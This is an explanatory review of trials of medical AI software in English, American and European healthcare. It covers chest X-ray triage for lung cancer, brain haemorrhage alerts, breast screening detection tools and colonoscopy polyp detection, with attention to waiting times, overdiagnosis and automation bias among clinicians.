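In England, the first test for patients with lung cancer is often a chest X-ray requested by their family doctor. If it looks suspicious, they should have a CT scan, which shows more detail, and then see a specialist. National guidance recommends doing the CT within 72 hours of the X-ray, preferably on the same day.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether triage software gets patients through these steps faster. The trial, LungIMPACT, covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors requested between July 2023 and December 2024 at five NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England. The software, qXR from the Indian company Qure.ai, analysed every X-ray, and the person writing the report could always see its findings. On randomly chosen days, it also sent a worklist notification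 so that staff could report suspected abnormalities immediately. The researchers randomised days because staffing and capacity vary from day to day. Prioritisation was on for 45,987 X-rays and off for 47,339.

| Median time from X-ray to | Prioritisation off | Prioritisation on |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| CT, counting only CTs within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
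| CT, counting all CTs | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis did not differ significantly either.

The median time to CT is longer than the median time to diagnosis because the two medians cover different groups of patients. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 patients, but 13,347 had a CT at some point, many of them for reasons unrelated to the X-ray. The CTs done within 14 days are a better test of the software, and they came no sooner with it than without it.

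Reports came 12.9 hours earlier, which is roughly 1% of a 46-day wait. The saving was probably larger for the X-rays that the software flagged, but even an instant report would have removed only 47 hours, or about 4% of the wait. The trial was large enough to detect a substantial benefit, since Woznitza and colleagues had calculated that 265 cancers per group would give them a 95% chance of detecting a ten-day reduction, and they had 269 and 289. Their confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 17%, or roughly a week, to an increase of about the same size.

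### Why a human reader saved a month

Some of the same researchers had earlier halved the time to diagnosis without any AI. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) describes the radioX trial, which covered 8,682 chest X-rays at Homerton University Hospital in London. In half-day sessions chosen at random, a radiographer trained to interpret X-rays reported each one before the patient left the department. Patients whose X-rays looked suspicious for lung cancer could have a CT the same day. The median time to diagnosis was 32 days for patients X-rayed in these sessions and 63 days for those X-rayed in standard sessions.

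The median time to a report in the standard sessions was one hour, so immediate reporting saved only about an hour, yet the diagnosis came a month sooner. An hour's delay matters a lot if the patient goes home in the meantime, because someone then has to contact her and find an appointment for the CT. In LungIMPACT, the median report came more than a day after the X-ray even with prioritisation on, so most patients had already left.

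The true effect of immediate reporting may be smaller than 31 days. The trial included only 49 cancers at a single hospital. The slowest quarter of patients waited at least 70 days with immediate reporting and at least 78 without it, a much smaller gap than between the medians. A nearby hospital that used standard reporting also had a median of 63 days, which makes it less likely that Homerton's standard sessions were unusually slow. However, that figure comes from only 11 cancers.

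Prioritisation in LungIMPACT hardly changed what happened after the report. On days with it, 88 patients had a CT on the same day as their X-ray and 241 had one within 72 hours, compared with 84 and 236 on days without it. Nick Woznitza, who led both trials, says in UCLH's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer* that "the bottleneck isn't the reporting". Patients still had to hear the result, get a CT appointment, see a specialist and wait for a meeting of doctors to discuss their case. National figures fit this explanation. The median wait is 2 days for a report on an X-ray requested by a family doctor and 15 days for a chest CT.

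Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, interviewed staff at the five sites. One department already had 13 radiographers who could write reports and offered same-day CTs before the software arrived, so staff expected little from it. A radiologist at a department without spare CT capacity compared making room for same-day scans to squeezing a balloon and asked, "if we're doing those now, what are we not doing?"

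Limited capacity is a plausible explanation, but the researchers did not test it directly. They note that radioX succeeded under similar constraints, though on a smaller scale. Homerton handled about 4,100 X-rays in its immediate sessions over roughly a year, whereas Leicester alone contributed more than 50,000 to LungIMPACT over a year and a half. A hospital may be able to find a few same-day CT slots a week but not many more.

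One objection is that LungIMPACT had little chance of succeeding because it left the rest of the pathway unchanged. The researchers could have required staff to review every flagged X-ray before the patient went home. Woznitza and colleagues reply that such a rule might have sped up diagnosis by itself, as it did in radioX, and the researchers would then have attributed its effect to the software. Staff in both groups were free to review X-rays immediately and to arrange a same-day CT.

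The reply is sound, but it narrows the conclusion to this: a hospital that buys prioritisation software and changes nothing else should not expect faster diagnoses. LungIMPACT doesn't show whether the software would help once same-day CTs are routine. To test that, researchers would have to offer same-day CTs to both groups and switch on prioritisation for only one. Without such a comparison, the software's effect is hard to separate from that of other changes. Woznitza and colleagues describe another trust where the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6 after it introduced AI, but that trust had extensively redesigned its pathway at the same time.

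In June 2026, three months after LungIMPACT appeared, the British government announced £20 million to bring AI for chest X-rays to every NHS trust in England by 2029. The Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) cites early data in which radiologists analysed scans in four days on average, compared with eight days "for the most complex cases" before. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of cases, and they concern reading time, the only measure that improved in LungIMPACT. But the government mainly presents the software as a second check on scans. LungIMPACT did not test that use, since staff could see the software's findings in both groups.

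### When the software and the radiologist disagreed

The software and the final report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. Experienced chest radiologists and reporting radiographers reviewed 26,505 of these. On 81% they found nothing that required action. Of the other 4,994, most needed only attention from the family doctor, but 672 raised a suspicion of lung cancer and 559 showed a nodule, a small spot on the lung, that called for a CT. (The paper's abstract puts the number with actionable findings at 6,750, but that includes 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.)

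Lung cancer was diagnosed after 232 of the 672 suspicious X-rays. The radiologist had not overlooked most of these cancers. The software checks for 29 kinds of abnormality, so it could agree with the radiologist about a mass in the lung but disagree about the size of the heart. In the whole trial, the radiologist's report was normal for only 86 of the 558 patients with lung cancer.

On X-rays where the software and the report disagreed, the reviewers rejected 5,783 of the 7,089 nodules and 447 of the 458 collapsed lungs the software had marked. These figures overstate its error rate because they leave out every X-ray on which it fully agreed with the report. Staff said they could dismiss most false findings quickly, but Stavropoulou and colleagues found that radiographers tended to go along with a flag even when they suspected it was wrong, because they were responsible for the report.

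Woznitza and colleagues also compared how long patients with cancer waited for their diagnosis:

| Radiologist's report | Software | Patients with cancer | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

The 53 patients in the third row may have had more to gain from the software than anyone gained from the reordering. If following up the software's finding had cut their median to 38 days, it would have saved them about 68 days, while prioritisation cut reporting time by half a day.

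That estimate is optimistic because the software may have flagged something other than the tumour, and some tumours may have been too faint on the X-ray for any radiologist to act on. The researchers knew of only a few cases in which the reporter had definitely made a mistake, and had not planned this comparison in advance. Doctors would also have to follow up the same kind of flag in many people without cancer, since only 0.6% of the X-rays led to a lung cancer diagnosis.

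### Brain haemorrhages

A delay of half a day matters much more when a patient is bleeding inside the skull. Ginat (2021), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, notes that half of the deaths from such haemorrhages occur within 24 hours and that the damage can become irreversible within the first few hours. Hospitals look for these haemorrhages with a CT scan of the head, and several companies sell software that alerts the radiologist to a suspected bleed.

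Savage, Tanwar and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, tested one such product, made by the Israeli company Aidoc, at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Radiologists read 3,716 head CTs without its help in May and June 2021, and 6,238 with it that autumn. A panel of radiologists settled cases where the software and the radiologist's report disagreed.

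The radiologists were right about 99.5% of scans without the software and 99.2% with it. Their sensitivity barely changed, from 98.6% to 98.9%, and their specificity fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.3%. Reports on scans that showed a haemorrhage took 147.1 minutes on average without the software and 149.9 minutes with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Accuracy had almost no room to improve, because the radiologists missed only about 10 of the 735 haemorrhages in the first period, a sensitivity of 98.6%. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* reports that Savage and colleagues also pointed to the readers' expertise, since all specialised in emergency or brain imaging. General radiologists or junior doctors might have gained more. The researchers also suspected that the alert had slowed the radiologists because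 it appeared in a pop-up window outside the worklist.

Aidoc objected that the study covered a single hospital and an old version of the algorithm. It also said that radiologists often give urgent results verbally and finish the written report later, so a real gain can fail to show up in the time to the written report.

The last objection is a good one, and a study at a university hospital in Basel partly answers it. *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images* (Seyam, Weikert and colleagues, 2022) measured how long radiologists took to tell the emergency department about a haemorrhage. The average fell from 70 minutes before the hospital introduced Aidoc's software to 63 minutes afterwards, though the confidence intervals overlap widely. As in LungIMPACT, the next step sped up little. The time until the emergency department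 asked for a neurologist or a neurosurgeon was 166 minutes before and 163 minutes after. Mortality was 16.4% before and 16.8% after.

The alert in Basel, like the one in Alabama, left the order of the worklist unchanged. *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?* (Bhalla and O'Connor, 2021) comments on a study by O'Neill and colleagues that tested whether this matters. A busy academic practice first showed alerts in a pop-up window, then marked flagged scans in the worklist, and finally had those scans read first. The pop-up and the mark had no effect on waiting times. Once the practice reordered the queue, flagged scans waited 12.0 minutes and unflagged ones 15.5. Reordering worked, but it could save only a few minutes because scans there waited only about a quarter of an hour.

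Larger gains come from places where scans wait for hours. Ginat studied Aidoc's software at a Chicago hospital, where it both moved flagged scans up the worklist and displayed a pop-up:

| Patients | Average wait, not flagged | Average wait, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 85 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Inpatient | 390 minutes | 352 minutes |
| Outpatient | 674 minutes | 70 minutes |

The difference for emergency patients was not statistically significant. Radiologists already read those scans first, and the overnight emergency radiologists read little else. Outpatient scans had the lowest priority, so an unexpected haemorrhage could sit in the queue for most of a day. But haemorrhages are much less common among outpatients, and the software flagged only 39 of their scans in about nine months.

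*Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) describes software aimed at such patients from the start. At Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, it checked 347 head CTs that doctors had ordered as routine and upgraded 94 of them to urgent. Radiologists read the upgraded scans after a median of 19 minutes and the others after a median of 512 minutes. The software had an AUROC of only 0.85, and about a third of its flags were wrong, but a false alarm just meant that a radiologist read a scan early.

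Five of the flagged scans showed new haemorrhages in outpatients. One patient was an 88-year-old woman on a blood thinner who had been confused for a week. A radiologist read her scan within 39 minutes, and doctors reversed the drug's effect before the bleed could grow. Nobody can know how she would have fared otherwise, but a routine scan could easily have waited until the next day. In this case the long delay was in the reading queue, and doctors had an effective treatment once they knew about the bleed.

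Both studies compare flagged scans with unflagged ones, which exaggerates the benefit. In the queueing example's busy clinic, flagged scans wait 2 minutes and unflagged ones 49, a gap of 47 minutes. Without the software, everyone would have waited 40 minutes, so it saved flagged patients only 38. The other 9 minutes are the extra time that unflagged patients waited. Flagged patients might also have had their scans read sooner anyway, for instance because they looked more ill.

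Comparing the periods before and after a hospital installs the software avoids that problem, but other things can change between the two periods. Bani-Sadr, Cotena and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world impact of an AI-driven teleradiology workflow for intracranial hemorrhage detection*, studied a network whose radiologists read emergency scans remotely. Reports took 26.6 minutes less on average in June 2021, with the software, than in June 2020, without it. The saving was about the same overnight, when remote readers covering several hospitals may well have long queues. But the 26.6 minutes is an average over all 572 patients, only 12% of whom had a haemorrhage, and reordering alone can't shorten the average wait. The radiologists may have read faster because they could see the software's findings, or the network may have had more staff or fewer scans in the second year. Three of the seven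 authors work for Avicenna.AI, which sells this kind of software.

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology*, a review, describes a study by Davis and colleagues in which the time to the report fell from 67 to 59 minutes and the length of stay from 471 to 425 minutes. Patients left 46 minutes earlier, although their reports came only 8 minutes earlier. A faster report can sometimes shorten a stay by more than the time saved on the report itself, as radioX showed, but a change elsewhere in the hospital could also have shortened the stays.

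Some researchers don't measure the effect on the queue. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports a "time gain" of about 59 minutes, which is how much sooner the software finished its analysis than the radiologist did. A patient benefits from this only if someone sees the result and acts on it before the radiologist would have read the scan.

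## Computer-aided detection in breast screening

Software in breast screening has mostly been used to help radiologists see cancers they would otherwise miss, whereas triage software changes when they read a scan. Screening programmes invite healthy women for regular mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and recall those whose images look suspicious for further tests. About five in every 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer. Most American clinics adopted an early generation of software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), but the largest studies there found no benefit. A newer generation based on deep learning helped radiologists find 29% more cancers in a Swedish randomised trial.

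### What early tests promised

CAD software searches a mammogram for patterns that can indicate cancer, such as masses and tiny calcium deposits, and marks them on the image. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* explains that the FDA requires radiologists to interpret the mammogram before they see the marks. They must then decide which marks are right, and they must not drop a finding of their own because the software didn't mark it. Used this way, CAD could only add to a radiologist's findings.

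The same review describes a study from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and CAD could have prevented 77% of those misses. That figure holds only if radiologists act on every correct mark. Freer and Ulissey then tried CAD on 12,860 women at one breast centre. Radiologists recorded their own reading, then looked at the software's marks and revised it. On their own they found 41 of 49 cancers, and the marks led them to the other eight, an increase of 19.5%. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. But this design compares two readings by the same radiologist, made minutes apart, so it can't show whether she reads less carefully the first time because she knows the software's marks will follow.

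Other tests used collections with a far higher proportion of cancers than is found in a clinic. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, of which 31, about one in four, came from women whose cancer was found after a normal screening result. With CAD, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32% to 42%, while the share of healthy women they recalled rose from 17% to 24%.

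The FDA approved CAD in 1998, but three years later radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to pay more for mammograms read with CAD, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, put the cost of CAD at more than $400 million a year.

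### What happened in American clinics

In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics in three states. Seven of the clinics had adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002, all of them the same product. Their results changed as follows:

| | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
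| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The changes in recalls, biopsies and specificity were statistically significant, but those in sensitivity and cancers found were not. Across all 43 clinics, after adjustment for differences between patients and radiologists, the AUROC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without.

The clinics that adopted CAD ended up recalling a larger share of women than the 36 clinics that never did, which recalled 11.2%. A drift back towards the average from an unusually low starting rate would therefore not fully explain the increase. A weakness of the study is that only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. Fenton's team calculated that a good test of sensitivity would need about 750,000 mammograms.

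Lehman and colleagues compared mammogram readings with and without CAD, using 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity was almost identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD didn't change the results, so inexperience with the software doesn't explain them.

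Of these radiologists, 107 had read mammograms both with and without CAD. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. This is the most worrying result in the study, but also one of the less certain ones, because these radiologists read few mammograms without CAD and may have used it for harder cases. Lehman and colleagues also urge caution.

Some studies had positive results. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that Gromet's group found higher sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls when a single radiologist used CAD. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* cites a systematic review in which most studies of CAD with a single reader found higher sensitivity, along with more recalls. The American clinic studies did not randomly assign mammograms to CAD, so a small benefit or a small harm remains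 possible. A gain of about 20%, as in Freer and Ulissey's study, is much harder to believe, because it would have raised the detection rate in Lehman's data from 4.1 to 4.9 per 1,000, which is above the confidence interval's upper limit of 4.4 for the rate with CAD.

Fenton's and Lehman's teams both found that CAD was associated with more diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, but not with more diagnoses of invasive cancer. CAD is good at spotting calcium deposits, a common sign of ductal carcinoma in situ. Some of these cancers would later have become invasive, but others would never have harmed the woman. The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* summarises a commentary on Lehman's results in which Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying for CAD.

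### Thousands of false marks for each extra cancer

Lehman and colleagues work through the most optimistic case, in which CAD raises detection by a fifth. Among 1,000 women, radiologists then find one cancer they would otherwise have missed. The software also makes between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks, which the radiologists have to dismiss while still acting on the mark for that cancer.

Radiologists can respond to the marks by recalling more women, as those at the seven clinics in Fenton's study did. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, radiologists were more likely to recall women whose mammograms had a mark, whether or not the women had cancer. This doesn't prove that the marks caused the recalls, since the software may mark features that radiologists would have found suspicious anyway.

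Radiologists can instead learn to dismiss the marks, as nurses can with sepsis alerts, and then they ignore correct marks along with false ones. In Lehman's later data, recalls were no more common with CAD than without it, as one would expect if radiologists had stopped paying attention to the marks. This can also happen with newer software. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers missed 45 cancers, 13 of which AI had correctly flagged.

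Neither response explains how CAD could make a radiologist miss more cancers. That would happen only if she treated unmarked areas as clear, which the FDA's instructions forbid. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study by Taplin and colleagues, in which radiologists looking at visible lesions without calcium deposits were less likely to call them abnormal if CAD had not marked them.

### Experiments on automation bias

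In clinic data, it is hard to separate automation bias, or undue trust in the machine, from the difficulty of the cases. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues isolated the bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by introducing errors deliberately. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

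| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's ratings were correct, the three groups did about equally well, so experience mattered mainly when the ratings were wrong. In those cases, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong. They had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

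The effect would probably be a different size in a clinic. Three in ten ratings were wrong, no patient's health was at stake, and a radiologist who chose a neighbouring category was counted as wrong even if the woman would have had the same follow-up. Every mammogram also came with a rating, so nobody knows how well the radiologists would have done on those 12 without one.

*Automation bias in action*, a later study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, used a real commercial product and tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the English screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers working alone found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but only 39% when they could see its output. They also looked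 at these images slightly less with the AI. These results rest on only 14 cancers, and the researchers had chosen an unusually large share of cases that the AI got wrong.

In contrast, on healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI. These experienced readers could reject a false mark, but the absence of a mark reassured them. A cancer the AI misses is therefore more dangerous than a false mark, even though staff complain about the false marks.

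The same influence on attention can help when the software is right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately.

### The MASAI trial

Sweden's screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*).

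About 90% of mammograms went to a single reader, so 100 women needed roughly 110 readings instead of 200. That is a reduction of 45%, close to the 44% measured in the trial.

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that a method is better, because some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. These are typically more aggressive than cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results for interval cancers. The detection rates below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

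| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out a 20% increase, so it narrowly passed. The trial shows that radiologists using AI can do slightly more than half the usual reading without many more interval cancers, but it does not establish that AI reduces their number.

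Automation bias can't have cancelled out the benefit, because the cancers that radiologists missed after a reassuring score are already among the 82. Counting these misses is an advantage of testing the software and its users together. An experiment that shows radiologists wrong ratings can measure how far they follow an error, but the harm in practice also depends on how often the software is wrong.

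Results from Germany are similar. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women in a programme where two radiologists also read each mammogram. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that PRAIM found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, while recalls were slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3. Among recalled women, 17.9% had cancer in the AI group and 14.9% in the other group. PRAIM did not randomise women, so differences between the groups could account for part of the improvement. The study is mainly valuable because it found a gain in routine screening in another country, without the extra recalls that CAD had brought to the clinics Fenton studied.

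### What had changed since CAD

The new software is much more selective. CAD marked 73 of the 89 cancer-free mammograms in the 19-radiologist study, or 82%. In MASAI, Transpara gave its top score to only about a tenth of mammograms. When researchers ran the same version on stored mammograms from Norway, it gave that score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 45% of interval cancers.

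The Norwegian and Swedish figures together give a rough idea of how this helps radiologists. If six of 1,000 women have a cancer that is detectable at screening, about five of the six are among the 100 women with the top score. One mammogram in 20 in that group therefore has a cancer, compared with about one in 900 among the other women. Under CAD, radiologists had to look for a rare cancer among thousands of false marks, whereas here the second reader spends time on the mammograms where cancer is fairly common.

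The workflow also uses the software's output whether or not a radiologist believes it, because a high score automatically brings in a second reader. *ScreenTrustCAD*, another Swedish study, separated the software from the radiologists even further. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the AI as an independent third reader whose results the two radiologists could not see. A high score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement rules out automation bias in the first two readings but saves no reading time.

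Sorting mammograms by risk may affect how radiologists read them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they recall women when they know a batch contains more cancers than usual.

Nobody has tested the old software in the new workflow, so it's impossible to say how much each change contributed. The old software would send 82% of healthy women's mammograms to a second reader, which would save little work, so the workflow probably needed the better model. The settings also differ. American radiologists usually read alone and recalled around one woman in ten, while radiologists in MASAI recalled about one in 50, according to the interim analysis summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* Clinics where one radiologist reads each mammogram can't assume they would get the Swedish result.

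A threshold chosen using stored mammograms may not suit new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 stored mammograms from the English health service. The software had a sensitivity of 54%, compared with 44% for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it live at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and the new mammograms differed enough from the stored ones that the threshold needed resetting.

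### Overdiagnosis and deaths

MASAI's sensitivity figures are less decisive than they look. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so finding a harmless cancer raises it. If the AI group had found only as many cancers at screening as the control group, with its own interval cancers unchanged, its sensitivity would have been about 76% instead of 80.5%.

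Radiologists found about 75 more cancers with AI, while interval cancers fell by only 11. The other 64 or so would presumably have been found at a later screening, years afterwards, or never. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This is encouraging, especially after CAD's record with ductal carcinoma in situ, but some small invasive cancers also grow slowly, and two years of follow-up is too short to tell how many of these women benefited from earlier diagnosis.

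No trial has yet shown that AI-supported screening prevents deaths from breast cancer. Interval cancers are a fairly close surrogate for deaths because they are cancers that screening failed to catch. Deaths are rarer and take longer to occur, so a trial measuring them would need more women and more years. Such a trial will also become harder to run, because many Swedish regions have already started using AI and will no longer have a comparison group.

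England began a larger trial, EDITH, in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and test whether AI tools improve early detection. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

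## Polyp detection during colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, the software works on live video while the doctor is still searching, whereas a mammogram is a finished image by the time software marks it. The doctor, called an endoscopist, passes a thin tube with a camera through the bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube out. *The AI in the room*, written by a surgeon for the British surgeons' association ASGBI, explains that the software draws a box around anything suspicious. The endoscopist decides whether the spot is a polyp, a small growth on the bowel wall, and can usually remove it right away. The software can only mark what the camera shows, so a polyp hidden behind a fold goes unmarked unless the endoscopist brings it into view.

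### Why trials count adenomas

Most bowel cancers develop from polyps. Trials count adenomas, which are benign polyps that can become cancer. They usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) reports that this rate ranges from 7% to 53% among endoscopists. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later or die of it.

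Bowel cancer is too rare for most trials to measure AI's effect on it. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues), the position statement of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, cites a model in which 82 of every 10,000 patients get bowel cancer within ten years of an ordinary colonoscopy, compared with 71 after one with AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 100,000 people in each group and ten years of follow-up. A trial needs only about 600 people in each group to detect a rise in the adenoma detection rate from 37% to 45%, and the results are available as soon as a laboratory has examined the polyps.

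The adenoma detection rate is a surrogate outcome, a measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about, which is cancer. It counts a colonoscopy that finds one tiny adenoma the same as one that finds three large ones. The evidence linking it to cancer comes from comparing endoscopists with each other. An endoscopist with a high rate probably inspects the bowel more thoroughly, and so finds more of the dangerous growths as well. If software raises the rate mainly by pointing out tiny adenomas, it may prevent fewer cancers than more careful inspection that raises the rate by the same amount.

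### More adenomas, but few more dangerous ones

The European statement draws on a review that pooled 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients:

| Share of patients with at least one | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Advanced growth | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Polyp that was not precancerous | 28.8% | 34.0% |

With AI, endoscopists found an adenoma in eight more of every 100 patients, an advanced growth in about one more and a harmless polyp in five more. Advanced growths are those whose size or appearance under a microscope makes them more likely to turn into cancer.

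The software does find adenomas that endoscopists overlook. In six of the trials, patients had two examinations in a row, so researchers could count what the first had missed. The first examination missed 35% of adenomas without AI and 16% with it.

*Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Detection of Advanced Neoplasias* (Mangas-Sanjuan, de-Castro and colleagues, 2023) reports a Spanish trial of 3,213 people whose stool tests had shown traces of blood. The main outcome was the detection of advanced growths, which endoscopists found in 34.8% of patients with AI and 34.6% without it. The confidence interval rules out a relative increase of more than 10%, whereas the pooled trials suggest about 16%. Endoscopists did find more growths of 5 mm or smaller with AI. Medtronic, which sells this kind of software, funded the trial, so the sponsor's influence is unlikely to explain the disappointing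 result.

Spanish endoscopists working without AI already found adenomas in 62% of patients, which left less room for AI to improve detection. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) also tested AI where detection was already high, in Taiwan. Detection increased significantly only among patients with a positive stool test. The increase came from tiny adenomas, and finding them meant that patients needed more frequent follow-up under American guidelines.

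Removing a harmless polyp carries a small risk of bleeding or a hole in the bowel wall. Cesare Hassan, who worked on an earlier meta-analysis, told the medical news site MDedge that the risks and costs of such overtreatment need more study, although most of the unnecessary removals in that analysis involved small polyps with a low risk of complications.

No trial in the review measured cancers or deaths. The model that Bretthauer and colleagues cite estimates them by simulating ten years in the lives of 100,000 people aged 60 to 69:

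| Per 10,000 patients over ten years | Without AI | With AI | Range of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 35 fewer to 17 more |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 10 fewer to 18 more |
| Patients needing follow-up colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,280 | 582 to 688 more |
| Bleeding | 19 | 20 | 9 fewer to 11 more |

By these figures, about 58 more people need follow-up colonoscopies for each cancer prevented. The extra follow-up is fairly certain, but the estimated range for cancers includes an increase, so the benefit is uncertain. The model's link between detection rates and cancer also comes from an observational study of endoscopists. Applying it here relies on the doubtful assumption that a higher adenoma detection rate protects patients as much when it comes from software as when it comes from an endoscopist's skill.

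### Detection in routine use

Stanford's largest outpatient endoscopy unit installed AI for three months in 2022. Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023) report in *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* that the adenoma detection rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% before. The rate did not change significantly at Stanford's five other units, which had no AI. Two randomised trials in everyday settings also found no significant improvement. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports rates of 38.4% with AI and 37.7% without it at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, and The Hospitalist describes a similar result from American community practices.

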